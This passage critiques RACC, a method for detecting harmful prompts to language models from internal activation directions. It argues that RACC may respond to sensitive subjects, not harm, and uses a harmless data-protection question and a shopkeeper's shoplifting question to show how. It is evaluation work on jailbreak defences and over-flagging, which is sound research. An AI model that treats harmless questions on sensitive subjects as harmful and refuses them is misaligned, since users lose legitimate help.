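It is also unclear whether RACC detects harm or only subjects associated with it. All its calibration prompts are harmful, so its directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones. In the researchers' case study, the prompt that activated the most pairs of directions was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?", a harmless question about a sensitive subject.

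The ordinary requests in the experiment were general instructions, which rarely touch on subjects such as crime or weapons. A harder test would add harmless questions about these subjects. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. If such questions raised RACC as much as harmful requests on the same subjects did, RACC would be measuring the range of sensitive topics in a test suite.
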